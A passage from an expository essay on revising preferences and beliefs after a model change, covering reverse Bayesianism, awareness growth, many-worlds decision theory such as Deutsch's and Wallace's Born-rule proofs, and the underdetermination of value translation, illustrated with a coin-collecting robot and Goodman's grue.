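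The economists Dominiak and Tserenjigmid showed in 2018 that the invariant risk preferences axiom follows from the other axioms. If one bet pays the lottery *p* in every old state and another pays *q*, the old agent ranks the bets as it ranks *p* and *q*. If both bets are then extended with the same payment in the new states, awareness consistency requires the new agent to rank them in the same order. The extended bets differ only in whether they pay *p* or *q* in the old states, so the new agent must also rank *p* and *q* in that order. Anyone who accepts awareness consistency must therefore accept the lottery test for old outcomes.

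In *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, Schipper (2025) reports that he and Ma ran an experiment and could not reject the hypothesis that participants' risk preferences stayed the same. However, the participants only became aware of extra outcomes in some lotteries. Schipper expects reverse Bayesianism to be less plausible for experiences that transform a person's outlook.

### Discoveries that rule out old states

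The theorem assumes that every state the agent considered possible remains possible. In 2020 Karni and Vierø, together with Quitzé Valenzuela-Stookey, dropped this assumption. Their example is an injured athlete deciding whether to take a painkiller. He is sure that without the drug he will be ready to compete next year but not next month, and he thinks the drug gives him an even chance of being ready next month. Then he learns that the drug is addictive, and that if he takes it, he certainly won't be ready next month and may never compete again.

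This discovery adds a consequence and rules out the state in which the drug would have worked. Awareness consistency would be too strict here, because some of the athlete's old bets were attractive only for what they paid in that state. The revised axiom covers only pairs of old bets that have equal payoffs in every state the discovery ruled out. The theorem then preserves relative probabilities only among the remaining states.

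Only one of the athlete's old states remains, the one in which he is ready next year whatever he does, so there is no ratio left to preserve. His utilities still carry over, so he should still prefer next month to next year, but he should now refuse the drug. As with the Panama doctors, a correct translation keeps his ranking of the old outcomes and reverses his ranking of the acts.

### Refinement and expansion

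In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson ask whether reverse Bayesianism holds outside Karni and Vierø's model. In their main example, you are deciding whether to go to a cinema that shows one foreign film each evening. You think tonight's film will be either French or German, and either a thriller or a comedy, which gives four possibilities.

You then realise that the language might be easy or difficult, which matters because your French and German are poor. This is a *refinement*, because it splits each of the four old possibilities in two, making eight. If you had instead realised that the film could be a drama, that would have been an *expansion*, because it would have added a French drama and a German drama to the original four.

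Suppose you thought a German film was twice as likely as a French one. Reverse Bayesianism requires you to keep that ratio in both cases. After a refinement, the old possibilities still cover everything that could happen, so their probabilities must stay the same.

The philosopher Richard Bradley also defends this rule. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, describes Bradley's example of someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that tomorrow will be cold and cloudy. When it occurs to her that the day could also be humid or dry, Bradley sees no reason for her to change the 20%. She only has to divide it between humid and dry versions of a cold, cloudy day.

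### Three counterexamples

Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule fails when a new possibility is relevant to how likely the old ones are. Nineteenth-century physicists had never considered special relativity, but they could consider whether everyone would measure the same speed of light, however fast they were moving. When Einstein presented his theory, physicists became more confident that the speed would be the same, relative to their confidence that it would vary.

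In their second, more ordinary case, your partner says she has to work late, and you then see her entering your best friend's house. You conclude that the two are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, a possibility you had not considered. You now think an affair is less likely, relative to a warm friendship, than you did before.

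Both cases are expansions, but the film example can also be made into a refinement that breaks the rule. You think the cinema's owner is rather simple-minded, so once you consider language, you expect the film's to be easy. You also associate easy language with thrillers, so you become more confident that the film is a thriller.

Suppose you thought thrillers and comedies equally likely, and now think there is an 80% chance that the language is easy. If 70% of easy films and 30% of difficult ones are thrillers, the chance of a thriller rises from 50% to 62%. A friend who speaks both languages perfectly could reason the same way. If she values a comedy at 10, a thriller at 0 and an evening at home at 4.5, the film used to be worth 5 to her and is now worth 3.8. She should stay at home, although she likes comedies as much as ever. (These numbers are invented too.)

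Someone could object that the example only corrects careless reasoning, since you already knew about the owner and should have expected a thriller. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you had not thought of language as something that could make a film easy or difficult, so you couldn't connect what you knew about the owner with the film's genre.

Another defence is that "thriller" no longer expresses the same proposition once you distinguish easy thrillers from difficult ones. But if every new distinction replaced the old propositions, there would be none left for reverse Bayesianism to apply to.

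You can also divide the change into two steps. First your awareness grows while the ratios stay the same, and then you revise your probabilities in light of the new possibility. Steele and Stefánsson call this artificial because nothing happens between the steps that could justify the revision. The separation would matter for the athlete if he had to decide after the first step but before the second. He might still take the drug after realising that it could end his career, if he had not yet realised that it rules out next month.

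### No general rule for keeping beliefs

Could a weaker rule survive these cases? Steele and Stefánsson consider one they call Awareness Rigidity. Let *T* be the proposition in the new model that covers everything the old model allowed. The rule says that, for any old proposition *A*,

new probability of *A* given *T* = old probability of *A*.

If you have just thought of dramas, *T* is "the film is a thriller or a comedy". The rule allows dramas to be evidence about the language. If they are nearly always French, for example, adding them would raise the overall chance of a French film. The rule requires only that you keep your old view about the language on the assumption that the film is not a drama.

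In a refinement, though, *T* covers every possibility, so Awareness Rigidity requires all the old probabilities to stay the same. The cinema owner case is a counterexample to this rule as well. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether the rule can fail in an expansion.

Steele and Stefánsson treat a person's possibilities as combinations of the basic propositions she can consider. When she adds a proposition about language, "thriller" then covers a different set of combinations, and it may become related to "French" or "comedy" in new ways. She therefore can't tell in advance which beliefs the new proposition will affect. They conclude that there is "no general notion of conservative change" for awareness growth.

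They still think the old ratio should stay the same if the new possibility is irrelevant to the two propositions being compared. In sampling, it often seems to be irrelevant. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies reverse Bayesianism to someone who draws an object of a kind she has never seen. For example, an ecologist who catches an unfamiliar beetle would keep her view of how common the familiar species are relative to one another.

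### Which old propositions to hold fixed

Mahtani found a different problem. Suppose you are staying in a flat with Bob, who is a tenant, and his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and think either of them is equally likely to be the singer. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant.

Before this, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" were equally likely. If that ratio can't change, the probability that the other tenant is singing must be zero, and the new idea can't be taken seriously. The natural response is to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely to be singing and let the probability that a tenant is singing rise.

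Now suppose someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. This case has the same form, but the natural response is different. If the new possibility gets a probability of 0.2 in each case, the results might be:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
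| Coin | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

You keep the ratio of your probabilities for landlord and Bob but change the ratio for heads and lion. Mahtani concludes that no restriction on the form of the propositions could give the right answer in both cases. She thinks the difference lies in attitudes you already had but weren't conscious of. For example, meeting another tenant would astonish you if you had often stayed in the flat, but not if this was your first visit and the flat looked shared.

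Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the problem into two stages. The agent first decides which of its new propositions correspond to which old ones, then extends its probabilities. Roussos suggests that the agent match them conservatively, keeping any earlier reasoning about its possibilities that the discovery has not disturbed. In the coin case, you still have every reason to treat heads and tails as the two equally likely results of a toss.

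A tester likewise has to settle the map first, and Mahtani's examples are further evidence that structure alone may not determine it.

### When the agent starts again

Some philosophers doubt that old probabilities should keep any special authority. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew imagines that you know nothing about Jan's politics and give a probability of 1/3 each to her being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might reasonably give each of the four positions a probability of 1/4, as you would have done if you had known about both kinds from the start. Your probability that Jan is a liberal would then rise from 1/3 to 1/2.

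The answer depends on how finely you divide the possibilities, as it does when you give equal weights to the parts of a split case. Pettigrew needs to claim only that starting again is reasonable, not that it is required.

He also took six standard arguments for conditionalisation and applied them to awareness growth. They no longer agree:

- Two ask which plan for revising your beliefs has the best expected results. You can't calculate this for discoveries you have not yet imagined, so these arguments allow any response.
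- Two require your present probabilities to be an average of the ones you might adopt later. This excludes almost nothing, because an equally odd response to some other discovery could balance an odd response to this one.
- Two require you to keep your old probabilities in a refinement but set no limit in an expansion.

Pettigrew thinks that even the strictest of these arguments applies only while you still trust your old probabilities. Finding out that you set them using an incomplete list of possibilities can be a good reason to stop trusting them. Usually, you lose trust only in the probabilities related to the new possibility. For example, learning that Jan might be a leftist need not change what you believe about your breakfast.

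Stefánsson is more optimistic about growth that people anticipate. In later work with Steele, he argues that rationality strictly limits how people can expect themselves to respond to it.

Schipper shows that even slight doubt can make an agent appear to break the rule. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that two events are equally likely and 10% confident that one is twice as likely as the other, and it acts on whichever view it finds most probable. After its awareness grows, there may be ten ways to extend the first view, each with 9% probability, and only one way to extend the second, which keeps its 10%. The agent then switches to the second view, although nothing it learned supports that view. It switches only because it acts on a single view. If it averaged over all of them, the ratio between the two events' probabilities would stay the same.

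When someone else chooses which new possibility to mention, that choice is evidence about them. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) studies a person who offers contracts without knowing the other person's costs, and who may learn from him that costs could be higher than she had imagined. The paper's rule preserves the old ratios between her probabilities only among the kinds of people she can't rule out after he tells her.

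### Preferences about the unknown

In Karni and Vierø's original theory, the agent always believes that its current list of possibilities is complete. *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014) adds a consequence that means "none of the above". A patient choosing between two medicines might know that each can succeed or fail, and suspect that each may have a side effect nobody has thought of. Her preferences then reveal the utility she assigns to the unknown, which is low if she fears it and high if it excites her.

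Suppose a patient ranks an unknown side effect below a failed treatment, and the side effect turns out to be better sleep. A tester should not require a translation of her values to rank better sleep below a failed treatment. Her low ranking covered everything she could not imagine, so it is poor evidence of what she thinks about sleep.

de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the view that all awareness growth is refinement, in which people become better at telling possibilities apart. A new possibility was then always part of "something else". Steele and Stefánsson doubt that someone can make sense of "something else" when she can't say what it might include. If de Canson is right, every addition is a kind of split, but the old ranking still doesn't determine what each part is worth.

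### What the ordering test can take from the theorem

Awareness consistency requires an agent to keep its whole ranking of lotteries over old outcomes and its ranking of any two bets that differ only in old states. The agent may change its ranking of acts that might lead to something new.

For instance, the robot values a coin in the jar at 10 and one under the sofa at 4. In its old model, using the hook was worth 8.2 and using the magnet 7.6. Suppose the new states have a total probability of 0.2, all of it on the state in which the hook pushes the coin through the crack and the magnet gets it into the jar. If a coin in the crack is worth 0, the hook is now worth about 6.6 and the magnet about 8.1. The robot should switch to the magnet, and this does not count against the translation.

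The theorem does not determine the value of a coin in the crack. A translation that gave it 50 would pass both the ordering test and the lottery test, and the robot would start pushing coins through the floor. An engineer would probably give a coin in the crack the same value as one in the drain, because both are out of reach. She would be relying on her knowledge of the robot's purpose, since no old ranking includes the crack.

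The counterexamples to reverse Bayesianism weaken the ordering test less than they weaken the theorem, because they concern beliefs. The friend who decided to stay at home still preferred comedies to thrillers. But if relative probabilities can change, awareness consistency fails, and a tester can no longer derive the lottery test from it. She has to assume invariant risk preferences directly, an axiom that was previously redundant. This assumption is reasonable for the robot, since a crack in the floor gives it no reason to value the jar differently. But the theorem doesn't support the assumption, because it only shows what follows from keeping old preferences.

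Karni and Vierø also assume that the new consequences include the old ones, and that the agent can recognise its old acts. "The coin is in the jar" and "use the hook" must mean the same thing before and after the change. This requirement is easy to meet when the robot learns about a crack and keeps the rest of its model. When it moves from coins to particles, the engineer has to match the old consequences and acts to those in the new model herself. The theorem does not cover old consequences that have split, or that have merged with others the agent valued differently.

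## When chances turn out to be branches that all happen

An agent that learns about a crack in the floor has more possibilities to consider, but still expects only one of them to come true. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of the world. An agent that adopts this view used to see a lottery as a chance of one prize, and now expects to receive every prize in some branch. Its old ordering ranked lotteries, so the tester has to decide what that ordering implies about an option that pays out every prize at once.

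### Branches and their weights

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by a *quantum state*, which gives each possible result of a measurement a complex number called its *amplitude*. Under the *Born rule*, the probability of a result is the square of its amplitude's size. Suppose a machine measures a particle and pays a prize if the result is "up". If the amplitudes of "up" and "down" are about 0.58 and 0.82, their squares are about 1/3 and 2/3, so the probability of winning the prize is about 1/3.

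Between measurements, the quantum state changes according to the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic. Textbooks usually treat a measurement as an exception, in which one result happens at random. In the mid-1950s the physicist Hugh Everett proposed dropping this exception. If the machine and its user also obey the equation, the state after the measurement has one part in which the machine shows "up" and the user sees "up", and another in which the machine shows "down" and the user sees "down". Contact with their surroundings soon stops the two parts from noticeably affecting each other, a process called *decoherence*. Each part then develops like a separate world, or *branch*. Each branch has a *branch weight* equal to its squared amplitude, so these two have weights of 1/3 and 2/3.

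Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, uses an experiment in which atoms reach a screen through two slits to explain why we can't adopt the simpler view that the quantum state only describes what we don't know about a single world. We add the amplitudes for the two routes before squaring them, so they can cancel. At some points on the screen, fewer atoms arrive with both slits open than the two slits would let through separately. If each atom took one unknown route, the probabilities of the two routes would add up and could never cancel.

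Wallace concludes that quantum mechanics as physicists now use it is a many-worlds theory, and that no rival matches all its results. In *Against Many Worlds* (2026), Adlam and Barandes argue that the many-worlds interpretation can't be right because it can't account for the Born rule. *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) still lists the meaning of probability among the interpretation's main difficulties. The tester doesn't have to settle this dispute, because the ordering test applies to an agent that has already accepted the new model.

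### Three ways to rank the same gamble

Suppose a gambler values three prizes at 6, 2.5 and 0, and his old preferences between lotteries fit these utilities. He can take 2.5 for certain or press a button on the machine. Button A gives him 6 in a branch of weight 1/3 and nothing in the other branch. Button B gives him 6 in a branch of weight 1/2 and nothing in the other. Here is how three rules would score his options:

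| Rule | Button A | Button B | 2.5 for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average by branch weight | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Average with both branches counted equally | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Average by branch weight, minus a tenth of the gap between the branches | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

When the gambler thought only one result would happen, he preferred button B to 2.5, and 2.5 to button A. Weighting by branch keeps both preferences. Counting the branches equally makes him press button A, and subtracting a tenth of the gap makes him refuse button B.

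All three rules rank 6 above 2.5 and 2.5 above 0 when the gambler receives the same prize in every branch. A test that checks only the order of definite outcomes therefore passes all three rules, while the lottery test passes only the first. The counterpart of each old lottery is easy to find in this case because the gambler is pressing the same buttons on the same machine.

### Deutsch's argument

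Some physicists and philosophers think a rational agent has to weight by branch, whatever it preferred before. Deutsch (1999), in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, tried to derive this from quantum mechanics without the Born rule and decision theory without probabilities. Besides transitive preferences, he assumed:

- **Additivity:** two payoffs received one after the other are worth the sum of their values.
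- **Substitutability:** replacing part of a game with something of equal value doesn't change the value of the whole.
- **The zero-sum rule:** the value of a game to the player and its value to the banker who pays him add up to zero.

Button B, whose value is *v*, is the simplest case because its two branches have equal weight. If the gambler has to pay 6 whatever happens, his payoffs become 0 and −6, and by additivity the game is worth *v* − 6. The banker who runs the original game also gets 0 in one branch and −6 in the other, and by the zero-sum rule his position is worth −*v*. The two games differ only in which result goes with which payoff. Since the amplitudes are equal, Deutsch treats them as the same game, so *v* − 6 = −*v*, and *v* = 3.

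This doesn't work directly for button A, where the gambler who pays 6 ends up with −6 at a weight of 2/3, while the banker has −6 at a weight of 1/3. Deutsch solves this by dividing the heavier branch. In the losing branch, the gambler makes another measurement with two equally weighted results, winning 1 on the first and losing 1 on the second. By the previous case, this side bet is worth nothing, so it doesn't change the value of button A. There are now three branches of weight 1/3, which pay 6, 1 and −1.

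Suppose these three branches are together worth *w*, and add a fourth branch of equal weight that pays *w*. The four-branch game is still worth *w*, because it combines two things that are each worth *w*. Four equal branches are an even gamble between two even gambles, so their value is the average, (6 + 1 − 1 + *w*)/4. Setting this equal to *w* gives *w* = 2, the same value that weighting by branch gives.

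The same method works for any weights that are fractions. For other weights, Deutsch bounds the game's value between the values of slightly better and slightly worse games whose weights are fractions.

In *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?*, Barnum, Caves and colleagues (1999) replied that Deutsch had included hidden assumptions about probability. Later work made one of his tacit assumptions explicit, *measurement neutrality*, although its defenders deny that it concerns probability. Deutsch assumes that the agent doesn't care how someone carries out a measurement, as long as it measures the right thing. But a direct measurement of button A's particle produces two branches and the version with a side bet produces three, so someone who cares about the number of branches has a reason to treat the two measurements differently.

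### Wallace's proof

Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, replaced measurement neutrality with more basic assumptions and derived it as a result. He also presented the proof in a 2012 book. Four of its axioms describe what an agent can do. It can give all its future selves any reward, create branches with any weights, and erase the record of a measurement while keeping the reward. It can also make any sufficiently small change to an available act. The other six concern its preferences:

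- **Ordering:** the agent can compare all its acts, and its comparisons are transitive.
- **Diachronic consistency:** if its future self in every branch will prefer one continuation to another, the agent prefers it now.
- **Microstate indifference:** the agent doesn't care about microscopic details that make no difference at the scale of everyday objects.
- **Branching indifference:** it doesn't care about an extra measurement that leaves all its rewards the same.
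- **State supervenience:** its preferences depend only on the physical state in which its acts leave its own branch.
- **Continuity:** a sufficiently small change to two acts doesn't reverse a preference between them.

Wallace also starts with equal weights. Suppose one version of button B pays on "up" and another pays on "down". In each version, the winner and the loser can erase the record of which result occurred, leaving only the prize or its absence. After erasure, the two versions end in the same quantum state, so by state supervenience the gambler is indifferent between the versions with erasure. Branching indifference and diachronic consistency imply that he is also indifferent to the erasure itself, so he must be indifferent between the original versions.

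For button A, the gambler's future self in the losing branch can make a pointless measurement that splits that branch into two of weight 1/3 each. He gets nothing in either, so he doesn't care whether he makes the measurement, and by diachronic consistency the gambler doesn't care beforehand. Button A is therefore as good as a machine with three equally weighted results, one of which wins. More generally, the argument shows that two acts are equally good if each reward has the same weight under both. Wallace then shows that putting more weight on the better of two prizes always makes an act better.

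The rest of the proof uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's method for lotteries, with branch weights in place of probabilities. Wallace proves that an agent who satisfies all the axioms has a utility function and always chooses the act with the highest weighted average utility across branches.

Mandolesi (2015), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, checked the proof's mathematics, found some problems and suggested corrections. In the second part of that study, Mandolesi (2018) examined the concepts and axioms and denied that the proof shows it would be rational to follow the Born rule. One worry is that the proof is circular, because Wallace uses decoherence to define the branches, and physicists may need the Born rule to say when the branches' effects on each other are small enough to ignore.

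Even if the proof is sound, an agent's old utilities may not carry over. Suppose the gambler learns about branches and raises the value of the middle prize from 2.5 to 3.2, keeping the others at 6 and 0. He still weights outcomes by branch and can satisfy every axiom, but he now refuses button B, which is worth only 3. His new ranking passes the order test but fails the lottery test. Wallace explicitly allows agents to change their utilities in this way when they think about the ethics of branching.

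### Weights as a measure of care

In an ordinary lottery, a probability measures how unsure the gambler is about what will happen. If he knows that both results will happen, it is unclear what a weight on each result measures. The philosopher Simon Saunders suggested that a person about to branch should still feel unsure which future self she will become. Greaves (2004) disagrees in *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, arguing that the person already knows that one successor will see "up" and another "down", and that there is no further fact to be ignorant of.

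Greaves treats branching like a case in which one person divides into two. The person has reason to care about both successors, and the branch weights measure how much she should care about each. In one example, you can sign a form before a measurement. If you sign, your successor in one branch gets chocolate and your successor in the other has to eat olives, which you hate. If you don't, neither gets anything. Suppose chocolate is as much better than nothing as olives are worse. You should sign only if you care more about the successor who gets chocolate, which on this view means his branch has a weight above 1/2.

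Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions*, asks why weight should matter in this way. Someone who accepts a small risk in a one-world lottery can largely ignore the person who would suffer from it, because that person almost certainly won't exist. In the many-worlds case, that person is certain to exist and suffer, so a low weight would have to be as good a reason to ignore the pain as a low probability is.

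One answer is that nobody has fully explained why probabilities should guide choices in a single world either. Greaves therefore thinks that if the proofs fail, people who accept many worlds could take it as a basic principle that they should care about each branch in proportion to its weight. Price replies that guiding decisions when we are unsure is simply what probabilities are for. If branching leaves nothing to be unsure about, the weights need some other justification.

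Adlam and Barandes make a similar point with a jar of 100 marbles, 43 of them red. The fraction of red marbles is 43%, but nothing has a 43% probability until someone draws a marble at random. Likewise, the weights of all the branches add up to 1, but no process picks one branch and discards the rest. Wallace and Greaves can accept this if weights only have to guide action, but Adlam and Barandes argue that the principles of rationality this would require are also unjustified.

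The weights may also matter for the evidence that convinced the gambler. If he presses button A ten times, he wins every time in some branch, and his successor there will think the machine always pays. That branch has a weight of (1/3)¹⁰, or about 0.000017. Physicists who take their results as support for quantum mechanics therefore need a reason to discount such branches. Greaves conjectures that if we should care about our successors in proportion to the weights of their branches, we should also count the usual experimental results as support for the theory.

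In *One world versus many*, Kent (2009) argues that a good measure of how much to care about each world can be a bad guide to what people should expect to observe. In his example, a civilisation simulates people who repeatedly press a red button. Each press replaces their world with two new simulations, one showing 0 and one showing 1, and feelings are three times as intense in the world showing 0. That gives some reason to care three times as much about that world. But after many presses, most simulated people have seen roughly equal numbers of zeros and ones, and very few have seen three times as many zeros as ones. Similarly, the gambler can't show that he should care about branches in proportion to their weight just by pointing to the experiments that made him accept the theory.

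### Why counting branches doesn't work

The most popular alternative is to count every branch equally, since the people in all of them are equally real. Physicists have put forward versions of this idea since at least the 1970s. The trouble is that a decohered quantum state doesn't contain a definite number of branches. Greaves gives three reasons:

- Decoherence only approximately determines how to divide the state, and a slightly different division can greatly change the number of branches.
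- Someone has to choose how finely to divide it. A very fine division produces parts that still affect each other, while a very coarse one lumps visibly different results together, and many choices between these extremes are reasonable.
- Branching is usually continuous, because it often depends on quantities such as position.

The total weight of the gambler's winning branches hardly changes between these divisions, whereas their share of a branch count could be almost anything. Kent replies that the weight isn't perfectly exact either, so an agent who uses it can't have the complete ranking that Wallace's proof requires. That is a fair objection to the proof, but it makes little difference to the gambler. Button A would beat 2.5 only if its winning weight rose from 1/3 to more than 5/12 (because 6 × 5/12 = 2.5), far more than the vagueness in the weights would allow.

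Even in a simplified model with definite branches, counting branches leads to odd behaviour. Button B starts with one winning branch and one losing branch, which gives it a value of 3. If the winner makes another two-result measurement without changing his prize, two of the three branches are winning ones and the value rises to 4. If the loser makes the extra measurement instead, the value falls to 2. The gambler would therefore pay his future self to make pointless measurements after winning and to avoid them after losing. Neither successor would have any reason of his own to do this, so Wallace rejects the counting rule as incompatible with branching indifference and diachronic consistency taken together.

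According to *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025), Saunders revived branch counting in 2021 by first dividing the state into branches of equal amplitude. Button A then has one winning branch for every two losing ones, so counting gives 2, the same as weighting. The two methods agree only because the weights determine what counts as one branch. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* objects that neither the core postulates of quantum mechanics nor Saunders's own view of probability justifies defining branches this way.

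Price suggests that an agent could give the same kind of consideration to every outcome that occurs, however many branches contain it. But as Adlam and Barandes point out, almost any pattern of events happens in some branch. Whichever button the gambler presses, the machine explodes in some branches and pays him by mistake in others. His options therefore contain nearly the same outcomes, and if weight doesn't matter, he has almost no reason to prefer one.

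### Caring about how prizes are spread

An agent can also use the weights and still care about how prizes are spread across branches. Price argues that many worlds gives people something new to have preferences about, the whole collection of branches. In a one-world lottery, the same person never both wins and loses.

Price imagines losing a leg to a shark at Bondi Beach. He would accept surgery to replace it despite a small risk of losing the other leg. But he would be much less happy to learn that the surgeons planned to copy his whole body and take a leg from the copy, leaving a real person with none. Price thinks that if every operation creates both lucky and unlucky patients, we might reasonably refuse to let some of our successors suffer so that others benefit modestly. We might object less to unequal good luck, as when someone buys lottery tickets so that one successor wins the jackpot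 while the others lose the price of a ticket.

Wallace replies first that an agent who worries about unlucky successors can give bad outcomes a lower utility and go on weighting by branch. His second reply is that an agent who refuses to accept any weight of severe suffering, however small, violates continuity. He admits that this reply is less important, because the proof uses continuity mainly to exclude infinite differences in value, which an extended version of the theory could allow.

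Changing the utilities doesn't capture every concern about spread. Consider the gambler who subtracts a tenth of the gap between his best and worst branches. Suppose a first measurement will give him 6 at a weight of 1/4 and 0 at a weight of 1/4. In the remaining branch, with a weight of 1/2, he can choose between 2.5 and button B. The gap will be 6 whatever he chooses there, so he compares these totals beforehand:

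| Plan for the remaining branch | Weighted average | After subtracting 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Take 2.5 | 2.75 | 2.15 |
| Press button B | 3 | 2.4 |

He wants his future self to press the button. But if that future self considers only the branches that will split from his own, he scores button B at 2.4 and takes the 2.5 instead. Diachronic consistency rules out this kind of conflict. Wallace argues that branching happens constantly, so an agent who faced such conflicts everywhere could never carry out a plan.

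The gambler can avoid the conflict if his future self keeps counting the people in the other branches. He would then get the same totals as before and press the button. But that choice violates state supervenience instead, because it depends on what happens outside his own branch. Price objects that the axioms assume agents care only about what happens within branches. Someone who cares about the whole collection of branches is not obviously irrational, just as a parent isn't irrational to leave $1,000 to each of seven children instead of $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh.

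The gambler's rule has a practical problem, though. If nearly everything happens in some branch, the gap between the best and worst branches is always enormous and almost never depends on what he does. Subtracting a tenth of that gap lowers every option's score by about the same amount, so he ends up weighting by branch after all. A rule that protects only the worst-off successor has a similar problem, because some successor is always in a terrible situation. To make the spread matter, the gambler would have to ignore branches of very low weight or use a measure of spread that gives them little influence. Either way, he would be treating some real people as less important because their branches have low weight.

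Other alternatives test how much consistency over time an agent needs. As a joke, the philosopher David Albert proposed caring more about branches in which you are fatter, because there is more of you there. Under this rule, button B is worth 3 if both the gambler's successors weigh 80 kilograms, but 3.75 if the winner grows to 100 kilograms and the loser shrinks to 60. The gambler would therefore want to make the winner eat and the loser diet, even though neither successor wants to. Wallace's appeal to diachronic consistency works well against this rule.

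The argument from diachronic consistency works less well against a wish for variety. In a case suggested by the philosopher Adam Elga, a student prefers physics to history but would like one successor to study each. Wallace objects that the successor who gets history could switch to physics without affecting the other. Kent answers that you can sensibly want one future self to be a king and another a beggar, even knowing that the beggar will try to become a king. People's values also change over time in ways they can't predict, so they satisfy diachronic consistency only roughly.

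Kent describes an agent who judges each option by its result at a chosen percentile, such as the 1st percentile counting from the worst. Suppose someone offers to pay this agent to stand in a radiation field with a 0.001% risk of death each second. He would accept each second separately, because the risk is below 1%, but he refuses a contract for a whole hour, which carries a risk of about 3.5%. Kent admits that this is a weakness, but thinks the rule is reasonable for separate decisions. The axioms seem to describe an agent who can plan well, but they don't seem to show that everyone who violates them is irrational.

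### Whether the old lottery preferences must survive

The lottery test leads to branch weighting much more quickly than Wallace's proof does. If the gambler must rank the buttons as he did when he thought they were lotteries, he has to use the branch weights as he used the probabilities. He must also keep his old utilities, so he can't raise the middle prize's utility to 3.2. The test needs no axioms about erasing records or pointless measurements, because the old ranking already determines how he weights the branches and values the prizes.

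But the test only shows what follows if the gambler keeps his lottery preferences, and gives him no reason to keep them. Someone who thinks branching changes what is at stake will reply that these preferences were about chances, and that he no longer faces chances when he presses a button.

His old idea of a chance now covers two different cases. Suppose he can win 6 either by pressing button B or by betting that the millionth digit of pi, which he doesn't know, is odd. He used to regard both bets as even chances and was indifferent between them. He now thinks button B produces one successor who wins and one who loses, while the bet on pi gives all his successors the same result. An agent who cares about the spread of results across branches could accept the bet on pi and refuse button B. His old indifference is weak evidence against that preference because, like the robot whose camera couldn't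 measure centimetres, he wasn't yet able to make the relevant distinction.

The tester could argue that the old preferences rested on the gambler's false belief that only one result would happen. By the rule for striking such preferences, she also has to show that correcting this belief would change his choice while he still wanted the same things for their own sake. If he already disliked inequality between people and regards his successors as separate people, he may have to give up button B to stay true to that concern. But if he cares only about how each successor fares, learning that they all exist gives him no obvious reason to choose differently.

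For a machine like the spare-change robot, the case for keeping lottery preferences is stronger. Its owner wanted a robot that takes sensible risks to collect coins, and probably never cared how coins are spread across branches. If the robot weights branches by the Born rule, it makes the same choices as a robot that believes in one world and uses the rule to assign probabilities, so the owner in each branch still has a robot that behaves like the one he bought. An engineer who made it averse to differences between branches would be adding a value of her own, and the robot would refuse gambles that its owner wanted it to take.

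## Why many different utility functions pass the test

The lottery test settled how the gambler should weigh branches because his old preferences covered every gamble he still faced. But most new models contain situations that no old preference covers, such as a coin in a crack between the floorboards. Neither the ordering test nor the lottery test limits how a translation values those situations, so many translations can pass.

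### Counting the orderings

Suppose the spare-change robot ranks four old cases: a coin in the jar (worth 10), under the sofa (4), in its owner's pocket (2) and down the drain (0). A translation that keeps this order must also rank the crack. The crack can go above all four cases, below all four, in any of the three gaps between them, or in a tie with any one of them. The ordering test accepts all nine placements.

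A second new case, such as a coin inside the vacuum cleaner, increases the number of possible orders. Without ties, the crack case can go in any of five positions. The ranking then contains five cases, so the vacuum cleaner case can go in any of six, which gives 5 × 6 = 30 possible orders. With ties, there are 91. In general, *n* old cases and *m* new ones allow (*n* + *m*)!/*n*! strict orders.

| New cases | Strict orders that keep the ranking of four old cases |
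|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 5 | 15,120 |
| 10 | 3,632,428,800 |

More old cases do not help by themselves. A new case has 2*n* + 1 possible positions among *n* ranked old ones, so a thousand old cases leave 2,001 positions.

When Dai described the robot, he wondered whether any good translation exists. A commenter replied that the problem is severely underdetermined, because requiring only that the robot still gathers change in its familiar surroundings leaves many translations open. The commenter saw no reason why adding more requirements would rule out every translation. A single change of model can cause both problems. If two cases that the robot ranked differently merge, no translation can keep the whole old ranking, yet the crack can still take any value.

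### Grue and quus

Philosophers have studied the same difficulty in other settings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains Goodman's example about evidence. Suppose that every emerald examined before a certain time *t* was green. Goodman called a thing *grue* if it is examined before *t* and is green, or is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses make different predictions about any emerald first examined after *t*.

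Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a definition mentions a time depends on which words you start with. A thing is *bleen* if it is examined before *t* and is blue, or is not examined before *t* and is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green" as "examined before *t* and grue, or not examined before *t* and bleen".

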